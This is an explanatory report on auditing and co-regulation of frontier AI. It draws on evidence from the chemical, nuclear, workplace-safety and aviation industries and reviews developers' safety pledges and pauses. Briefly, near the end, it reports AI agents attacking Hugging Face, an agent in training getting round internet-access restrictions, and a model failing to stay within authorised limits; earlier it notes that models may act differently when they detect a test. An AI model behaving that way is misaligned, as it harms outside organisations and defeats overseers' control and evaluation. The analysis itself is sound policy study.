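Some of the current evaluators have other business ties too. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but an auditor that hoped to be bought by its client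 could hardly be independent of it.

### Should governments do the auditing themselves?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in high-risk industries, to see which work suits public bodies and which suits private firms. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that examine a model's internals, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and the developer's claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight could test models from the outside and audit companies' governance and security, which they already do in other industries. The public bodies might still need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union, as regulators of nuclear safety and medicines do.

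Private auditors can pay more than government ones, which helps them recruit experts. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing helps avoid concentrating power over AI in a single institution. They would therefore leave most auditing to private organisations, while governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones.

The expertise gap can be smaller than this suggests. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. ARI argues that a well-funded government could maintain deep expertise but would probably struggle with the workload as developers and models multiplied. ARI would start with government examiners and add private ones only after officials had certified that enough good auditors existed.

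Governments can protect secrets with security clearances and legal penalties for leaks, which might reassure a developer that fears its auditor will work for a rival next. However, officials may keep too much from the public, as they did with the June testing framework. Private auditors can often publish more, but only if their contracts allow it.

A public body's clearest advantage is legal power. A private auditor that is refused access can only complain or leave, whereas a legislature can give an inspector the right to enter and can punish a developer that obstructs the inspection. Governments can give private auditors some of this power by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has, and by granting rights of access. Someone still has to decide whether the developer's safety policy is good enough. ARI would let private auditors check whether a developer had followed its policy, but never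 whether the policy was adequate.

### Can an audit mean anything if the science is unsettled?

Many researchers doubt that today's tests can show that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results apply much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that adding tools and other agents to a test introduces more sources of variation. Models may also behave differently if they detect a test.

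Auditors also need a very large number of tests to show that a model rarely fails. Suppose a model passes all of 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails less than 1 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million attempts, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Even then, a model that handled 100 million similar requests a day could fail up to 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

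An audit therefore can't certify that a frontier model is safe. It can show that a particular safety claim is false, since one successful attack proves that a safeguard doesn't always work. It was useful for METR and Redwood to find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, even though nobody knows how to measure the overall safety of an AI agent.

Even without settled science, an auditor can also establish many ordinary facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described, reported bad results as well as good ones, and delayed a release when its policy required it. An auditor with access to the test logs would have a good chance of catching the developer in the last section's example, which saved $50 million by secretly skipping tests.

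Readers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad one. The public has long misunderstood financial audits in a similar way, tending to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud when auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each report state its level of assurance, its assumptions and the changes that would make it invalid.

Audits could also help with diffuse harm. An auditor could check whether a developer looks for propaganda campaigns on its service and acts on what it finds, even if voters never learn which posts were AI-generated. Brundage and colleagues include large-scale disinformation among the risks to audit. But they leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, which are hard to link to any one company's actions.

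## How well has co-regulation worked in other industries?

Older industries have tried most of the arrangements people now propose for AI, and researchers have measured some of the results. The American chemical industry provides the best test of an industry code, because companies first policed their own compliance and later had to hire outside auditors. American nuclear operators inspected one another, but a public regulator could also close their plants.

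### Responsible Care and pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak hurt every American chemical company because most people did not distinguish one from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

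Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any.

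King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry. Then they compared the association's members with chemical companies that had not joined.

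The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in their line of business, and they then improved no faster than non-members. In some of King and Lenox's statistical models, members improved more slowly, but this difference was not significant after allowing for lasting differences between companies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement even if Responsible Care had contributed nothing to it.

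The programme may have helped indirectly. Companies outside it began to improve faster after 1990, perhaps because campaigners and customers paid more attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, and so looked dirtier by comparison.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They tried to separate the effect of the Responsible Care programme from companies' reasons for joining it, partly by using each company's membership of the industry association before the programme existed. Plants in the programme produced 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution, on average, than comparable plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap was equal to between three and four years of ordinary progress.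 The estimate assumes that earlier membership did not affect pollution in some other way.

A voluntary programme could make pollution worse if it relieved companies of outside pressure. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because a company that has an accident can point to the code as proof that it was following accepted practice. Outsiders also find it harder to identify the worst polluters when every company makes the same promises. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more damage to other chemical companies after a major crisis, and that this effect shrank once the industry set up its programme. Responsible Care may therefore have protected the industry's reputation without reducing its pollution.

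### Why might accidents have fallen when pollution did not?

The same codes covered safety, where the results look better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of such accidents at members' plants by 69.3 per cent.

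In the raw figures, however, plants in the programme had more accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* report about 1.6 accidents a year for every 100 plants in the programme and 1.1 for every 100 plants outside it. But companies with dangerous plants may have been more likely to join. To allow for this, the researchers looked at the share of each company's toxic emissions that came from pollutants federal law already required it to cut. A company with a high share could join cheaply because it had to reduce its pollution anyway, and they argue that cutting these pollutants would not directly prevent explosions or falls.

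This method implies that members would have had 4.3 accidents a year for every 100 plants without the programme. That is hard to believe, because it is almost four times the actual rate at plants outside it. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants, or a little under a third. The larger estimate was also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. Responsible Care may well have reduced accidents, but probably by far less than 69 per cent.

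If the difference between accidents and pollution is real, companies' financial incentives may explain it. An explosion exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often reduce the danger by being more careful. Workers also help because they don't want to be hurt. Reducing pollution usually means buying new equipment, and a company may gain nothing from cutting a pollutant that the law doesn't restrict. Companies in the programme may therefore have worked to prevent accidents, which would cost them money, while neglecting pollution, whose harm was spread across the surrounding population. An AI industry code could similarly reduce cyberattacks but not disinformation.

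### What did outside auditors add?

King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care needed well-informed outsiders who could impose sanctions. The association eventually brought in outsiders but gave them little power to penalize companies.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes the programme's weak early checks. In 1992 a consumer group called 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about policies the plants were supposed to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. The consumer group repeated its survey in 1998 and found that only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

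From 2005, every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system and had to renew the certificate every three years. Two studies compared how members and non-members changed after the requirement began. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

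These results don't prove that certification was useless. Serious accidents are rare, and the 2014 version of the accident study included only 150, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Members may also have already been doing what they could to prevent accidents. But pollution is much easier to measure, and it didn't improve on average either.

A plausible reason is that the audits certified a company's management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures for managing waste while releasing a lot of it. The association had also never expelled a member for failing to comply, according to the 2014 version. Better auditing did reduce pollution in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors measured emissions against a legal limit.

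A weak certificate may also attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) compared websites that display seals to reassure visitors with websites that don't, using a security company's tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A rival scheme, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites with its seal were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

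The comparison is limited because TRUSTe mainly certified privacy policies, and a site could follow its policy while sending people spam. It also doesn't show that a seal made any site worse. But the explanation is convincing: an honest site with a good reputation gains little from a seal, while a dubious one gains a lot if the issuer hardly checks. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

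An AI accreditation scheme that was easy to pass could likewise be most attractive to developers that customers already have reason to distrust.

### Nuclear operators as "hostages of each other"

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and that the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence. That year the utilities that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' dependence on one another, since another bad accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

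INPO sent teams to inspect each plant about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The teams included experienced staff on loan from other utilities. INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public but used them to embarrass weak performers in front of other chief executives. A presentation by Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among INPO's other ways of holding members to account.

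INPO had no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did. It licensed every plant and ran its own inspections. King and Lenox recount that Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far INPO could get without that gorilla. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a board committee at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, which Austin (1988), one of the company's executives, forwarded to the NRC:

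| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found clear evidence of declining performance and told the company's top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO inspected earlier than usual and gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5 |
| January 1986 | Managers were defensive when INPO presented its findings, so Pate sent the chief executive a special letter |
| October 1986 | INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4 |
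| March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO found many of the old problems and returned the grade to 5 |

An internal investigation then heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point. Some had played video games on duty. INPO had correctly identified the plant as badly run 27 months before the shutdown, but peer pressure had not made its managers fix it. The NRC's order made INPO's opinion much harder to ignore. Pate told the board committee that the company's recovery plan would probably not bring lasting change, because the underlying problems were at headquarters. The company's chief executive and president left in 1988, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

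Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed to this, because every American nuclear utility belonged to it, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO and the NRC also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

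INPO's influence came with secrecy, which may have made utilities more candid but also kept information from the public. GAO found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own inspections. But on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public might not have learned of the problem. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

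Other industries would struggle to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for oil drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports the commission's view that an industry's survival may depend on its worst performers, but notes that only 26 utilities owned all of America's nuclear sites. Government regulation also reduced competition between the utilities, so they had less reason than most companies to hide good ideas from one another. Frontier AI has even fewer companies, but they compete intensely and guard their methods.

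### Fewer inspections for safer workplaces

A government can also reward good firms by inspecting them less. American workplace inspectors are scarce. In *Holding the Line*, a report from a think tank sympathetic to unions, Cohn and Mast (2025) calculate that fewer than 2,000 inspectors cover 161 million workers and would need 185 years to visit every workplace once.

Since 1982 OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, has run the Voluntary Protection Programs. A workplace can apply if it has a strong safety system and, for the top level, fewer injuries than its industry's average. OSHA sends a team to check. If OSHA admits the workplace, it stops routine inspections there, though it still responds to deaths and complaints. The general duty clause and OSHA's detailed standards continue to apply.

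GAO's 2009 review, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, found that OSHA lacked the controls to ensure that only qualified sites took part. The number of participating sites had more than doubled in five years, from 1,039 to 2,174. At 30 sites someone had died at work since 2003, but the files did not show that officials had then reconsidered whether the site belonged in the scheme. OSHA had also set no goals or measures for the scheme's performance.

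GAO examined how OSHA managed the scheme and had no comparison group, so it could not determine whether joining reduced injuries. Low injury rates at participating sites would not show that it did, because the scheme's top level admits only sites that already have low rates.

The evidence on the effects of routine inspections is much better. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injuries at the inspected ones fell by 9.4 per cent (with a plausible range of 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The study found no sign that inspections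 reduced employment, sales or business survival.

Inspections were assigned at random, so this result is more trustworthy than any finding about Responsible Care or INPO. But the workplaces studied were dangerous, and inspections might achieve less at workplaces safe enough for the voluntary scheme. Exempting a firm from inspection does little harm if the regulator has chosen well and keeps checking that the firm still deserves the exemption, but OSHA apparently did not check carefully enough.

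Frontier AI has no large group of low-risk companies to exempt. A regulator with a handful of developers to inspect could visit them all every year, so it would have much less reason than OSHA to give up routine inspections.

### When do firms keep a promise to police themselves?

Under the EPA's 1995 Audit Policy, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violations can receive a much smaller penalty. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of the companies that committed to self-policing under the policy improved their compliance.

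Companies were more likely to follow through on self-policing if regulators frequently inspected them and their competitors. Companies with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through, although they were the ones regulators most needed to police themselves.

Companies were also more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. This partly supports Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin with persuasion. A company that makes the promise under threat of a fine may only be trying to placate the official. But persuasion worked best where inspectors were already watching, so the finding offers little support for governments that ask for promises they cannot check.

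Short and Toffel's study was observational, and companies chose whether to make the promise. Those that volunteered without a threat may already have cared more about compliance. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on companies' good motives but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American aviation goes further than any of these schemes, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers act on its behalf. These employees check designs and test results against the government's rules while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised their work.

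The practical justification for delegation was that the FAA could not match Boeing's engineers in number or in knowledge of the aircraft. Delegation of some kind goes back decades, and the system also had a good record. Between early 2009 and the end of 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and many of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not fully understand the change. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans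 for checking it were adequate.

A 2020 investigation by a committee of the House of Representatives, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay he considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

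After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a solution, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

Official inquiries disagreed about whether delegation itself was to blame. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than replace it. The House committee described excessive delegation and conflicts of interest. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge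 that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

The case shows that a mandatory system with strong penalties can still fail when the regulator knows less than the company it regulates. The FAA could refuse to certify any aircraft, but it could not use that power sensibly without knowing what the software did. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff would face a similar problem, and would start with much less technical experience than the FAA had.

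### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

Andrew King, one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes face pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and have clear and impartial checks. The cases above suggest two more conditions for success: people can see the harm, and companies share a reputation.

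| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Does frontier AI have it? | How the choice of cases limits the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but did not reduce pollution | For some harms. The victim of a cyberattack can report it, but few voters can trace disinformation to a model | One programme, with uncertain accident figures |
| Shared reputation | It led chemical and nuclear companies to organise, but chemical companies could protect it without polluting less | Partly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents led to an investigation of several companies, but developers also compete to look safer than their rivals | Researchers chose industries that had organised, and can't observe those that might have |
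| Outside checks | Random inspections reduced injuries, but certifying chemical companies' management had no measurable effect | Partly. Some evaluators now work inside developers, which still control much of what they see | Only the inspection study used random selection, and it tested public inspectors |
| Credible backstop | The NRC closed Peach Bottom after peer pressure had failed, while the chemical association never expelled anyone | In Europe, on paper, since the Commission can fine developers. In the United States, mostly after harm has occurred | INPO is a single case with no comparison group |

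The nuclear industry met all four conditions, so we can't tell from its success which ones mattered. It might have done just as well with the NRC alone. Chemical companies in Responsible Care shared a reputation, but the program had weak checks and no credible sanction, and adding certification without a sanction changed little. This fits the view that checks need a credible sanction behind them, but the two industries differ in many other ways.

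Studying only INPO would make peer inspection look better than it is, and the Boeing case has the opposite problem. Investigators studied the delegation of certification to Boeing in detail only after two aircraft had crashed, and delegated certifications that go well don't prompt congressional inquiries. Counting only the disasters would therefore make delegation look worse than it is.

All of these industries also survived their worst accidents and had time to change, which might not be possible after a much larger AI disaster.

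Finally, researchers can study only harm that somebody has measured. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because American law made every large plant report its emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable public record of how often frontier developers' models help with fraud, propaganda or attacks, so outsiders might not be able to tell if an AI industry code failed as Responsible Care did on pollution.

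## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

Frontier developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, but most of the available evidence on whether they kept them comes from the companies' own publications.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to protect their models' weights from theft, and to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

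In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

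The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Thomas wants to turn into a regulator, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Some of those ten hardly develop models of their own, so promises to protect model weights were never very relevant to them.

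Scores varied even more between promises than between companies:

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% | This is also good advertising |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither scored well by default. The eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
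| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with the government | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that allowed this |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% | The wording is very vague |

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security would score zero for protecting its weights if it published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish what the company did, and a company might have good reason to say little about its security, since a detailed description could help a thief. But each of the three security practices in the rubric was disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

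The rubric could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because many companies might have tested their models and published the results without the commitments.

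### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments announced a second set of promises, which 20 companies eventually signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks would be intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the intolerable level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

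Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Wildeford reported from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published theirs around the time of the summit there. The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish, but in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had still not published one, including the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

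Not every published framework contained the central promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* examines 12 frameworks and lists nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Cohere's is on neither list.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, some borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which is perhaps natural for a young field. More worryingly, the wording was often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

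The most recent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the grades are the experts' opinions, but whether a company has published a framework is a matter of fact.

| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Published a framework by June 2026? | Grade for its framework |
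|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

The panel complained that few frameworks had numerical thresholds and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, for example. One reviewer considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment.

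These frameworks also barely address diffuse harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, they focus mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, though some developers cover other risks. Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its framework. Under most of the other frameworks, a company could comply fully while its models spread large numbers of false claims during an election campaign.

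The signatories at Seoul also promised to report publicly what their models could do. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points out that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports such information. Outsiders easily noticed that the card was missing, but it would have been much harder for them to tell if Google had run a poor test.

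### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy worked by "if-then" commitments. If a model became good enough at biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, for instance, then Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would stop training or releasing such models until they were. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since:

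| Version | Main changes to the commitments |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pledged to pause without adequate safeguards, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Widened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. Doubled the interval between full rounds of tests to six months |
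| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause. Added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Stated that Anthropic remained free to pause. Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of risk reports |

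Anthropic followed much of the early policy. It developed filters that block dangerous questions about chemistry and biology, and switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to build these safeguards. The company was also fairly open about small failures. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these lapses. The new version of the policy relaxed two of the requirements that Anthropic had missed.

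Anthropic dropped the pledge mainly because of competition. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do useful safety research. It admits that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic also had trouble telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company hoped, and some of the safeguards it might need later were more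 than any single firm could put in place. The research organisation RAND considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a similarly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that its model is safe. Neither applies if even one close competitor cannot make that case. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when developers are most tempted to neglect safety.

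Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the change broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some now regarded every developer's safety promises as worthless. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, at first took a similar view but became more favourable. They point out that the wider exception of 2024 had already made the pledge conditional, although Anthropic let people believe it was firm. The old pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one that nobody will follow. But they note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they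 argue that a company so worried about its rivals should be campaigning harder for regulation.

In a narrow sense, Anthropic did not break its own policy, because it had reserved the right to change it and there is no public evidence that it released a model the old version would have forced it to hold back. But the new policy conflicts with the Seoul commitment. Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold, whatever its rivals did, and the new policy lets it go ahead because others are careless.

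The Future of Life Institute found that three other signatories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework has allowed adjustments in response to competitors since April 2025, so Anthropic's rewrite did not start the trend. Axios commented in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

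### Developers that paused anyway

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause. Their support depended on leading companies in several countries, including China, all stopping at once on terms that everyone could verify, and no company offered to stop first.

Within three months, two of the developers had unilaterally stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

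OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

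These decisions are real evidence that developers are willing to keep their commitments. Delaying a flagship product costs money and gives rivals time to catch up, and in a simple model of a race, no developer does it alone. The shelved release is the most impressive case because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model.

The other pauses are less impressive because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work only after their systems had broken into other organisations, when more incidents would have brought lawsuits and harsher laws. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same. The pauses with known lengths also lasted only weeks, whereas the old pledge could in principle have stopped a developer for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. Stopping for a year would be a much greater sacrifice, because the developer would lose customers to a competitor.

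OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume the work it paused in September. It said it would do so once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no public test for that confidence. Outsiders learned of the pauses mostly from the companies and had no independent way to check what had stopped.

### How long did the companies take to disclose incidents?

Developers can't be said to have broken a promise of prompt disclosure if they never made one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in its survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Anthropic had a written procedure for reporting them to the authorities within the legal deadlines. The delays in 2026 varied widely:

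| Incident | How long disclosure took | Who was told |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | The public |
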